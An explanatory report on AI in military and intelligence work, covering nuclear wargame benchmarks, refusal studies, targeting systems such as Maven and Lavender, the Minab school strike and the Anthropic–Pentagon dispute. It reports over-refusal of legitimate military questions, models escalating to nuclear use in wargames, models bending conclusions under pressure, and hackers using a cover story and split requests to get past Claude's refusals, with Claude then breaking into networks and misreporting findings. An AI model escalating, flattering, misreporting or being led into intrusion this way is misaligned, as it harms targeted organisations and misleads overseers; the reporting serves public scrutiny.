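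At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, and Gemini chose it deliberately in one of them. In the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a lesser escalation, but the game replaced it with all-out war under a rule that occasionally made a player's move more extreme to represent accidents. Payne counts these two accidents in GPT-5.2's rate of all-out war, so accidents may also have raised the 95% figure for tactical use.

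GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against other models and rarely used nuclear weapons in them. In the eight games with a deadline, it used them every time and won six. Payne notes that these scenarios also differed in other ways, so the time limit may not explain the whole change. Even so, a developer that tested GPT-5.2 only in open-ended games would have judged it far more cautious than it was.

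*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the newest of these studies, comes from CSIS and Scale AI, which also builds planning software for the Pentagon. Two specialists in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation. The team turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing which country the model advised and adding sentences that raised the pressure. They gave each prompt to eight models five times, shuffling the answers. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and several Chinese models.

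In the escalation scenarios, the models chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 8% (Baidu's ERNIE) to 23% (Zhipu's GLM) of answers. Nearly all of these were threats. Every model chose actual use in less than 2% of answers, and Claude never did. On average, the models chose nuclear options in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues point out that some differences between countries may be reasonable, because states have different nuclear doctrines.

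The figure of less than 2% can't be compared directly with Payne's 95% because it counts decisions rather than games. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, or 31 decisions between the two players. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, nearly half of the games would include it at least once. The rest of the gap probably comes from the setting, since Payne's models faced an opponent that was also escalating.

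The models' answers also varied between runs. All five runs of the same escalation prompt agreed only 43% of the time, ranging from 25% for DeepSeek to 72% for Gemini. On 24% of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A staff officer who asked once would see only one of these answers, probably with a persuasive rationale. But consistency does not guarantee restraint, since Gemini was the most consistent model and also chose nuclear use most often.

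*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found that some models recommend a nuclear strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English.

The newest models in these crisis tests from the three largest American developers are GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All three companies have since released stronger models, which may behave quite differently.

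### From a game to a real staff

A model playing a national leader has a different task from one advising military planners. Payne's scenarios had winners and losers, fictional leaders with set personalities, and in some cases a warning that the opportunity might not come again. A model that acts aggressively in such a role may be following its instructions well. Real military planners would ask for several options with the risks of each, and could reject them all.

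A fixed list of answers can also hide what a model would otherwise advise. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts, the models chose it in 19% of escalation answers and 39% of other answers. Most of the alternatives the models proposed resembled a listed option with conditions attached, and only one had a nuclear element. On arms control, the models rejected the listed choices in 14 of 24 answers. In all 14, they proposed conditional cooperation, which the original list did not offer.

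The system an army installs may also differ from the public model. It has its own instructions, access to classified documents and perhaps further training, any of which could make it more or less cautious. None of these tests measure what people do with the advice. A commander might ignore a reckless recommendation, or give more serious thought to making a nuclear threat because the software listed it beside a trade embargo.

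A more informative test would give two groups of officers the same crisis, let only one group use the model, and compare their decisions. For now, the games mainly reveal weaknesses worth checking for, such as sensitivity to deadlines and wording, and can't be used to estimate how often a model would lead a real staff into a war.

### Intelligence analysis

Payne's games also tested a basic intelligence skill, predicting the opponent's next move. On a scale where all-out nuclear war is 1,000, Claude's predictions in open-ended games were off by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. GPT-5.2 tended to underestimate aggression.

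The worst prediction errors came near deadlines. In one game, Gemini wrote that an opponent's habit of "crying wolf" might hide a real attack, but predicted only a nuclear threat. The game ended that turn in all-out nuclear war. Human analysts make the same kind of mistake. If software condensed Gemini's assessment to its conclusion, the reader would not see the warning.

A model's assessment may also shift towards what the analyst expects. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) tested 14 frontier models on data analysis, first with neutral questions and then with pressure towards a particular conclusion. The models that were most accurate on neutral questions were often among the most likely to change their conclusions under pressure. If the same is true of intelligence work, an agency that picks the model with the highest accuracy score could get one whose conclusions change easily under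 pressure. An analyst who asks for evidence that a convoy is preparing to attack might get a different assessment from one who asks what the convoy is doing. Agencies could check for this by asking both questions about the same file.

A model's output may also depend on which country is involved. Jensen and colleagues cite an evaluation based on United Nations Security Council records in which models generally favoured Western nations and disfavoured Russia. An American analyst might find such a bias hard to notice.

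*CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to an analyst's actual work. It tests models on sorting public sources, searching for more material and drafting a report on hackers. Chen, Feng and colleagues argue that earlier tests relied too much on multiple-choice questions, which analysts rarely receive, and on whether a model's wording matched a reference text. They also found limitations in current models, and their own system lets experts correct the output as it develops.

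An agency could test translation fairly easily, because it has messages that its linguists have already translated. Measuring average quality isn't enough, because a translation may read well even if it drops the "not" from "the convoy will not move tonight". Summaries are harder to score, because a good one has to preserve disagreements between sources.

**Example (invented): forty tanks**

One informant reports 40 tanks at a depot, and another says all 40 are inflatable decoys. A model summarises this as "about 40 tanks, some of which may be decoys". Neither source said this, though it sounds balanced. A good summary would present both reports as conflicting.

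Scoring can also reward false confidence. If a test gives one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one or a blank, a model loses nothing by guessing. The multiple-choice test of military law works this way. Suppose an agency thinks a false report does three times as much harm as a true one does good, and so deducts three points for each wrong answer. Guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 75%. Under that rule, a model that is 60% sure where a general is staying should say it doesn't know.

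### Refusals of military requests

Armed forces complain that commercial models refuse legitimate questions. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 public models on 221 questions written by US Army veterans, one of whom had spent 20 years in the special forces. The table shows some of the results.

| Model | Answered | Refused | Evaded, left blank or lacked information |
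|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 25.8% | 7.6% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46.6% | 33.5% | 19.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.4% | 54.6% | 3.0% |
| Grok 4 | 42.1% | 45.1% | 12.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 39.2% | 45.1% | 15.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2% | 95.2% | 0.6% |

The veterans chose realistic questions that a model was likely to refuse, so these figures do not show how often the models refuse military questions in general. Johns and colleagues removed violent content from their questions about military rules and found few refusals. Some of those refusals were plainly mistakes, since words such as "engage" seem to have led Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 3 8B to refuse questions about when troops may fire.

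**Example (invented): the cost to a headquarters**

Suppose a headquarters asks 10,000 questions a month and 200 of them resemble the veterans' questions. A model that refuses 95% of those will refuse 190, or 1.9% of the total. If 3,000 resemble them instead, it will refuse 2,850, and the staff will probably stop using it.

Employees of EdgeRunner AI wrote the study, and the company makes military models and benefits if commercial ones look unsuitable. But one of its own models did no better, refusing 96.7% of the veterans' questions. An earlier paper, *EdgeRunner 20B* (2025), had described this small military model as competitive with GPT-5 on military tasks. The public GPT model on which the company built it refused 97.0%. The company's training evidently taught the model about military work without changing what it would refuse.

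FitzGerald and colleagues tested the versions that ordinary customers can use, not Claude Gov. The results are good evidence that armed forces need different refusal settings from the public, but much weaker evidence for an "any lawful use" clause, because a developer can train a model to answer questions about explosives and ambushes and still forbid fully autonomous weapons in its contract.

Counting refusals also can't show whether a model refuses the right requests, since a model that answered every request would get a perfect score. Drinkall describes a 2025 study by Mavi and colleagues that gave models unlawful targeting orders and treated refusal as the correct response. A developer that loosens its refusals for a military customer should run both kinds of test on the same version of the model, preferably including orders that are less obviously illegal, such as a strike on a barracks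 that is now a field hospital according to the file.

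## What is known from real operations

Armed forces already use AI to prepare attacks, usually under a rule that a person approves each one. Officials confirm some of these uses in general terms, and journalists learn more from anonymous sources. Error rates are mostly secret. Several of the best-known systems use image recognition or scoring software and contain no language model, so they are better evidence about human approval than about frontier developers' products.

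### Project Maven and the Maven Smart System

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in drone video, because its analysts could not watch all the footage. Google supplied some of the software until more than 4,000 employees signed a letter of protest in 2018 and the company gave up the contract. Palantir took over. An article that the campaign group Palestina Komitee republished describes how the company built Maven into a system that follows a target from first detection to the order to strike. In outline, the Maven Smart System works like this:

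1. It takes in satellite images, drone video, intercepted signals and other sensor data, and shows them on a shared map.
2. Image-recognition software marks objects that may be vehicles, launchers or buildings of interest.
3. Staff compare a marked object with other sources and decide whether to nominate it as a target.
4. The software suggests which available weapon could hit it.
5. A commander approves or rejects the attack.

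Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, told Bloomberg in February 2024 that AI software had helped find targets for more than 85 air strikes in Iraq and Syria that month. Moore said a person checked every step that involved AI. She also described an exercise in which software that recommended weapons and the order of attack often did worse than people.

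The clearest reported benefit is speed. In *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University studied the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which used Maven in a series of exercises. The corps aimed to match the targeting cell of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which had about 2,000 people, and did so with about 20. One targeting officer told Bloomberg that he could approve 80 targets an hour with Maven (one every 45 seconds) and 30 without it (one every two minutes).

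Pentagon data published in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times show that Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly, compared with 84% for human analysts. Maven's accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility. The software has probably improved since then. The figures also don't separate objects that Maven missed from objects that it mistook for something else. The difference matters because labeling a farm truck as a launcher can get the driver killed, whereas missing a tank means the army loses a target.

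Claude, which Palantir added to Maven, can read an informant's report or an intercepted order, answer questions about it in plain language and draft a ranked list. Image recognition can't read such documents, so Claude's main contribution was probably handling text, though neither Palantir nor Anthropic has published an account of what it does in Maven.

### Lavender in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation of a system called Lavender in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner, Local Call. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender scored residents of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to an armed group. The army disputed much of his account.

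| | The officers' account | The army's reply |
|---|---|---|
| What Lavender is | Software that marks people as suspected militants | A database for cross-checking intelligence, not a list of people to attack |
| Number marked | Up to 37,000 in the first weeks of the war | No figure |
| Human review | About 20 seconds, mainly to confirm that the target was a man | Analysts must check independently that a target is lawful |
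| Error rate | About 10%, from a manual check of a few hundred cases | No figure |
| Civilian deaths allowed | 15 to 20 for a junior militant in the first weeks | Officers assess each strike individually |

The army also said it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. But it has acknowledged a separate system, the Gospel, which helps produce targets quickly.

If the officers' figures are right, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on the list were not militants. At 20 seconds each, one officer could have reviewed the whole list in just over 200 hours. Checking that the target was male would have caught few of the mistakes, since a policeman or a man with a militant's old phone would pass. One officer said he had "zero added-value as a human" apart from being a stamp of approval.

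The army did not attack everyone on the list, so 3,700 is not an estimate of mistaken killings. The 20-second figure may also apply only to the officers who spoke to Abraham, or only to one stage of a longer process. Kahn and colleagues doubt such reports, and no outsider has seen the logs that would show whether the reports are accurate.

People also made the reported choices about civilian deaths. According to the officers, commanders decided how many bystanders a strike could kill and preferred to attack militants at home, where families were present. A more accurate model would not have changed either choice.

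### Ukraine's self-guiding drones

Small attack drones usually send video to a pilot, who steers them by radio. Jamming often breaks the link in the last few hundred metres, where the drone flies low and close to the enemy. Ukrainian forces therefore fit some drones with a small computer and a camera. The pilot picks a target on the screen, the software locks on to its image, and the drone steers itself the rest of the way even if it loses the signal.

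Ukrainian officials and manufacturers discuss these drones openly, partly to attract buyers and donors. In 2025 Auterion, a drone software company, announced a Pentagon contract to send Ukraine 33,000 guidance kits. Kateryna Bondar's 2025 CSIS study of Ukraine's autonomous warfare reported that self-guidance raised the share of drones that hit their target from 10–20% to about 70–80%. An increase from 15% to 75% would cut the average number of drones needed per hit from about 6.7 to 1.3.

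This is the best evidence for partially autonomous weapons, although the estimate does not come from a controlled trial. The estimate measures whether the drone reached the target the pilot chose, not whether that target was a good choice. Once the link fails, the pilot can't call off the attack if a civilian car pulls up beside the target. Since the last stretch of the flight takes only seconds, that risk is much smaller than with a weapon that searches for an hour.

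Software that picks its own targets seems to work less well. A Ukrainian developer told Air Force Times that automatic targeting finds fewer than half of the targets because soldiers camouflage their equipment. The manufacturers the outlet interviewed want a person to make the final decision to strike. Another Ukrainian company, Saker, told New Scientist in 2023 that its drones had already attacked on a small scale without an operator's approval. Nobody has published the results of those attacks.

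None of this needs a frontier model. The guidance software has to run on a cheap computer inside the drone, so a large developer that refused to work on such weapons would hardly affect them.

### The capture of Nicolás Maduro

On January 3, 2026, US forces attacked sites around Caracas, seized Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and flew him to New York to face criminal charges. Dozens of Venezuelan and Cuban personnel died. The United States has confirmed the operation but has not publicly explained what part AI played.

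The Wall Street Journal reported in February, citing unnamed sources, that the military had used Claude through Palantir. Axios added that the military used it during the operation against Maduro as well as in the preparations. Anthropic would not discuss whether Claude had been used in any particular operation. The reports don't establish what Claude did. It might have summarised reports on Maduro's guards, translated intercepted calls or helped to schedule aircraft, and each of these uses would raise different questions.

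Anthropic and the Pentagon quarreled afterward, but the reported use may not have broken either of the company's two limits. Finding a foreign president is foreign intelligence, and people carried out the raid. Many international lawyers still considered the operation illegal because no armed attack by Venezuela justified it, an objection that limits on types of use do not address.

### The 2026 war with Iran

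The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. Central Command said its forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a Wall Street Journal count of more than 3,000 in the first days. It also cites a warning that the Pentagon had underfunded oversight of lethal decisions.

*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials said Maven identified top-priority targets and helped choose weapons, a task at which Moore's software had fallen short a few years earlier. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools", according to the news aggregator Particle News. He also said that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when.

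Claude's role is known mainly from the press. The Washington Post reported that Maven, with Claude built into it, suggested hundreds of targets during the planning, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The Decoder puts the number at roughly 1,000 on the first day. That is close to the number of targets US forces struck, so someone may have confused the two figures in retelling. If both are right, either commanders accepted almost everything the system proposed or the system mostly repeated targets that staff already had, but the public can't tell which.

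The pace of the strikes also doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target. Staff handled 20 targets a day if they prepared the first 1,000 over 50 working days, but close to 500 a day if they prepared most of them in the last two days. The slower pace is more plausible for buildings, because armies usually keep lists of fixed sites for years, but mobile launchers have to be found during the fighting.

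### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab, next to an Iranian Revolutionary Guard compound. Amnesty International counted 156 deaths, including more than 120 children. Iranian state media reported 168, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. Egypt Independent cites a later Iranian figure of 168 children and 14 adults.

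The Pentagon has investigated the strike on an Iranian school but has not published its findings. Early findings pointed to an American strike, probably caused by an intelligence error, according to a March report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A formal investigation followed (Michigan Public, *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school*, 2026), and investigators sent their findings to Central Command in April. An official told Egypt Independent that the delay since then was because the failures went back years and needed further investigation. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). In October the Pentagon planned to hold the report until after the November elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian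 Kids* (2026), and it appears not to have released the report by early December.

#### How an old record survived

The Los Angeles Times gives the most detailed account, as summarised by The Decoder. The United States had once classified the building as a naval facility. In 2019 an analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a digital intelligence tool that was not linked to the database the military uses to develop targets. Staff later reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. The New York Times found that the images they relied on were seven years old.

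The database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years late. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing problems in 2020.

Another optional safeguard was "target vetting", in which analysts check whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone asked for vetting of this one. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable to skip the step on the first day of a campaign. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), CNN's sources said that senior officials had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, and that this contributed directly to the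 strike.

#### Whether the United States broke the law

Amnesty found that guided weapons hit the school directly, along with 12 structures in the compound, and concluded that US forces had not taken feasible precautions. In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission also concluded that the school building was the missile's intended point of impact.

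The mission based its conclusion on "recklessness", not on a finding that the attackers knew they were killing children, and called the failure to identify the school "beyond mere negligence" (quoted in Anzalone, 2026, *UN Report*). Rona (2026) argues in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* that the mission could have made a more convincing case. The White House and the State Department rejected the report, which has no binding force.

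#### What part AI played

No published account establishes whether Maven or Claude put the school on the target list. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former officials and people familiar with the campaign who blamed human error. Those sources may have had reasons to protect the software or its buyers, but the incorrect record was older than any language model in Maven, which supports their account.

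Still, a mistake in a database can pass through an AI system without the system causing it. There are at least three possibilities:

- Staff took the building from the old list and AI had no part in it.
- Maven or Claude read the old entry and ranked the building as a target, which would have made it look freshly confirmed.
- AI did not handle this target, but the number of targets it helped to produce left less time to check the rest.

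Human approval would have been a weak safeguard in all three cases. An officer who sees "naval facility" beside a set of coordinates and an old photograph has no reason to refuse. Several reviews took place here, but they failed because the reviewers had neither the analyst's note nor a recent picture.

*Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) groups the strike with two earlier ones in Afghanistan. In 2015 US forces killed at least 42 people at a medical facility, and in 2021 they killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after misidentifying them. Both strikes happened without a language model. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, and that targeting had withered as a profession during two decades of counterterrorism.

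The same software might have prevented the mistake. Some targeting specialists want it to compare each target with public sources such as Google Maps and flag anything odd for a person to check.

**Example (invented): checking the old entries**

Suppose a command has 3,000 targets, 600 of them based on information more than five years old. Software compares those 600 with recent maps and images and flags 60 that seem to have changed. If an analyst needs half an hour for each, checking all 60 takes 30 hours, or one working day for a team of four or five.

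A developer could ask a military customer to run such a check before using a model to propose new targets. The check would protect against outdated records better than an additional sign-off would.

### What intelligence agencies have disclosed

Intelligence agencies describe language models mainly as tools for reading. In 2024 the Associated Press reported that thousands of analysts across the US intelligence agencies were using Osiris, a tool the CIA had developed. It summarises unclassified material that is public or commercially available, gives references and answers follow-up questions. The same year, Microsoft gave the agencies a version of GPT-4 on a network cut off from the internet. In September 2024 the heads of the CIA and Britain's MI6 wrote in the Financial Times that both services used generative AI to summarise material, suggest ideas and find important information in large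 collections.

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency analyses satellite images for the US government. In 2025 its director at the time, Frank Whitworth, said it had begun to issue some intelligence products that no human had worked on, labelled as such. The label is useful only if it stays attached when someone copies the finding into a target file.

These statements show that analysis with language models is routine, but they contain almost no results. One of the few figures comes from an older project, Sable Spear, in which the Defense Intelligence Agency used AI to trace the fentanyl trade. Officials told the Associated Press that the AI found twice as many companies and several times as many people in illegal or suspicious trade as human analysts had. They did not say how many of those turned out to be innocent, and a program that flags people on weaker evidence will nearly always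 find more suspects.

In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that Israel's Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, kept recordings of vast numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft investigated, found evidence supporting parts of the story, and in September switched off some of the storage and AI services the unit used. It said it does not provide technology for the mass surveillance of civilians.

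In this case, Microsoft applied its rule to protect people who were not the customer's own citizens, which a ban on domestic surveillance would not do. Microsoft could act because the data was on its own commercial cloud, but it learned of the practice from newspapers because its privacy commitments kept it from reading the customer's files.

### A Chinese espionage campaign that used Claude

Foreign states also use American models to spy. In February 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft closed accounts they linked to government hackers from Russia, China, Iran and North Korea. The hackers had mostly used the models for research. The Russian group, for example, had asked about satellite communications and radar imaging.

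In November 2025 Anthropic described a much larger role for a model. It said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, its programming agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The group got into a small number of them. The campaign went through these steps:

1. The hackers chose the targets and built a framework that gave Claude its tasks.
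2. They told Claude that it was working for a security firm on authorised tests, and split the attack into small requests that looked harmless on their own.
3. Claude mapped the targets' networks, looked for weaknesses and wrote code to exploit them.
4. It collected passwords, copied data and sorted the data by intelligence value.
5. It wrote up the results so that the hackers could continue later.

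Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at four to six important points in each attack, such as to approve the move from scouting to breaking in. So the hackers, too, kept a human in the loop, but the campaign still ran faster than any human team could have managed. Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the hackers had to check its results.

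Anthropic is the only source for most of this. It did not name the victims, and some security researchers complained that it had published too little technical detail for others to confirm its account. The company also had reasons to reveal the campaign and to present its own detection favourably.

If the account is accurate, a cover story got past the refusals Anthropic had trained into the model, and monitoring worked, but only after some break-ins. Anthropic could monitor the hackers only because they used its own service rather than an open model or a classified network. The episode also partly supports the argument for supplying democratic agencies, because it shows that refusing them would not keep language models out of espionage.

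### Precision, speed and oversight without a comparison group

The evidence on speed is the strongest. The exercises with Maven, Cooper's statements and the officers' accounts of Lavender all point to staffs handling more targets with fewer people or in less time. But nobody has published how many targets the US would have struck on the first day in Iran without AI. The US had planned for months and had many aircraft and missiles in place, so it would have started fast anyway.

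Precision is much harder to judge. The best test would give similar staffs similar targets, let only some of them use AI, and investigate every strike. This isn't possible in war, and armies often don't find out whom they killed. The New York Times obtained the Pentagon's assessments of more than 1,300 reports of civilian casualties from its air war in the Middle East since 2014. They describe flawed intelligence and rushed targeting years before Claude existed. In one case, a child being dragged by a man was mistaken for a "heavy object".

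Those records also omit many deaths. For *The Uncounted* (2017), Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of 103 air strikes in northern Iraq and found that one in five had killed civilians. The US-led coalition had acknowledged civilian deaths in about one in 157 of its strikes. If the official count for these older strikes was too low by a factor of about 30, a lower official count for strikes with AI would be weak evidence that they killed fewer civilians.

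**Example (invented): one known mistake in 3,000**

Suppose that 30 of 3,000 targets are wrong, an error rate of 1%. If outsiders learn of only the worst mistake, the known error rate is about 0.03%. The known rate would be the same if three targets were wrong and outsiders learned of one, although the true rate would be ten times lower.

The Minab strike became known because so many children died in one place and videos of it survived. Newspapers might never report a mistaken strike on a house with four people in it.

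Officials have confirmed that people approve attacks, and no good evidence contradicts them for American strikes. It is unclear how closely those people examine the targets. In both Gaza and Minab, people reportedly approved or reviewed targets without the facts they needed to reject them. Two cases can't show how often this happens, especially since they are known only because something went wrong.

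Armed forces could publish much better evidence without revealing targets. Central Command presumably records when officers open each target file and when they approve it. It could release the typical review time, the age of the intelligence and the share of proposed targets that officers rejected, with separate figures for targets proposed by software and by people. A low rejection rate could mean either good proposals or careless officers, so the command would also need to report how many planted false targets its officers caught.

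## The Anthropic dispute as a test of permission with limits

Anthropic prohibited the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon used Claude for about two years with these two limits in place, and no published account shows that they ever stopped a military operation. The Pentagon then declared Anthropic a national security risk after the company refused to drop them. The dispute is therefore a good test of whether a developer can permit foreign intelligence and supervised weapons while keeping such limits.

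The most detailed account of events is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), in which she ruled mostly for Anthropic. The government did not dispute most of the facts in it, although many come from declarations by Anthropic's staff.

### From the talks to the ultimatum

While the limits were in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. The main complaint on record came from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where Claude refused some requests in 2025. The agency was using the commercial version instead of Claude Gov, and Anthropic helped fix the problem.

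In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing Claude's use on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept the two limits. From December 4 to March 4, Amodei exchanged emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous attacks reliably, and that using it for mass surveillance might collect more about Americans than the user intended. He offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

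The government later made two events from these months part of its case. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on December 4 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the limits. Then an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, apparently the January raid on Caracas. The record doesn't show whether the executive's concern was moral, legal or technical. Before the Pentagon took any action against Anthropic, Amodei told it that the company had no objection to that use.

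Hegseth met Amodei on February 24, 2026. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government does not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a formal finding that bars a supplier's product from defence systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without the limits. Together, the threats treated Claude as both essential and a danger to national security. Anthropic refused on February 26.

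### The March designation and the six-month removal

On the afternoon of February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation on social media and added that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic.

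The paperwork came afterwards. Michael wrote a four-page memorandum on March 2, Hegseth signed the formal determination on March 3, and Anthropic received notice on March 4. In the memorandum, Michael called Anthropic "hostile" and warned that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Yet on the morning of March 4, he emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all systems within 180 days, or by about September 1.

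Hegseth had used two laws, which define the risk differently and send challenges to different courts:

| | Section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Defence act for 2011 | 2018 |
| Who might cause harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
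| Court | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington |
| Result | Struck down on August 27 | Upheld on September 25 |

Anthropic challenged both designations on March 9.

### Judge Lin's rulings

On March 26 Lin blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the Section 3252 designation while the case continued. Her injunction did not require the Pentagon to use Claude, and the department could still change suppliers by lawful means.

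In August Lin struck down all three measures. Her main finding was that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. She relied largely on the government's own words. Hegseth had accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael's memorandum said the risk had increased partly because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The measures also came the day after Amodei's public statement.

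The government replied that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years and had suffered no penalty until it refused the contract term. Lin answered that, by the government's own account in court, its real worry was that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model, whatever the contract said. Accepting the term would not have removed that worry, so she concluded that the refusal alone did not explain the designation. Her reasoning overlooks that a customer might reasonably trust a supplier more once it has signed. But the government's explanation doesn't account for Michael's email of March 4, in which he was still trying to reach a deal with a company he had just called an unacceptable threat.

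Lin also found that Anthropic did not fit the statute, because Section 3252 is about covert sabotage and Anthropic had stated its terms openly. Hegseth had also skipped required steps. He had to tell Congress which less intrusive measures he had considered, but his letters discussed none. The risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract. The government conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority to ban contractors from all commercial dealings with Anthropic.

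### The D.C. Circuit's reading of "manipulate"

The appeals court was more receptive to the government from the start, and in April it refused to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed financial harm to one company against the danger of courts managing the Pentagon's AI supply during a war.

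At the May hearing, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, argued that if the Pentagon feared hidden restrictions in future versions of Claude, it could take the less intrusive step of deciding whether to buy each new version, according to Courthouse News.

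The court ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one on September 25. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), and Rao joined it. Their argument about the statute has four steps:

1. Under the 2018 law, a supply chain risk exists if anybody might "manipulate" how a product is designed or operates and thereby "deny" its function.
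2. Anthropic admits that it trains Claude not to perform certain tasks.
3. The company's good intentions don't matter, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".
4. Anthropic cannot reach into a copy that the Pentagon has already installed, but the Pentagon will need new versions, and each will carry choices that Anthropic made in training.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at greater length, including the third and fourth steps. Katsas answered the suggestion that the Pentagon could keep the version it had by writing that the Pentagon could not use AI systems "trapped in amber".

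The wording of the law partly supports Katsas. Congress wrote "any person" in 2018, where the older law has "an adversary", and it attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list. But every frontier developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so on Katsas's reading they all manipulate their products. The law does require the Pentagon to find that an exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. The majority accepted Hegseth's preference for a "clean break" over studying each use of Claude. If courts accept such findings this readily, the requirement will protect few suppliers.

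Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside nearby words such as "sabotage" and concluded that it means deliberate subversion and deception. In her view, the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". Bot Mutiny also quotes her warning that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

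**Example (invented): three suppliers of mapping software**

The first supplier hides code that would disable its maps in wartime. The second tells the Pentagon that its software will not plan routes through a chemical spill, because the data there are poor. The third supplier's software has no such block, but its contract forbids using the maps to follow American citizens.

On Henderson's reading, only the first supplier is a supply chain risk. On Katsas's reading, the second probably is too, because it designed the software to deny a function. The third has changed nothing in its product but could still count as one, because the majority also included a dispute over Anthropic's contract terms among the reasons to doubt that Claude would perform as needed.

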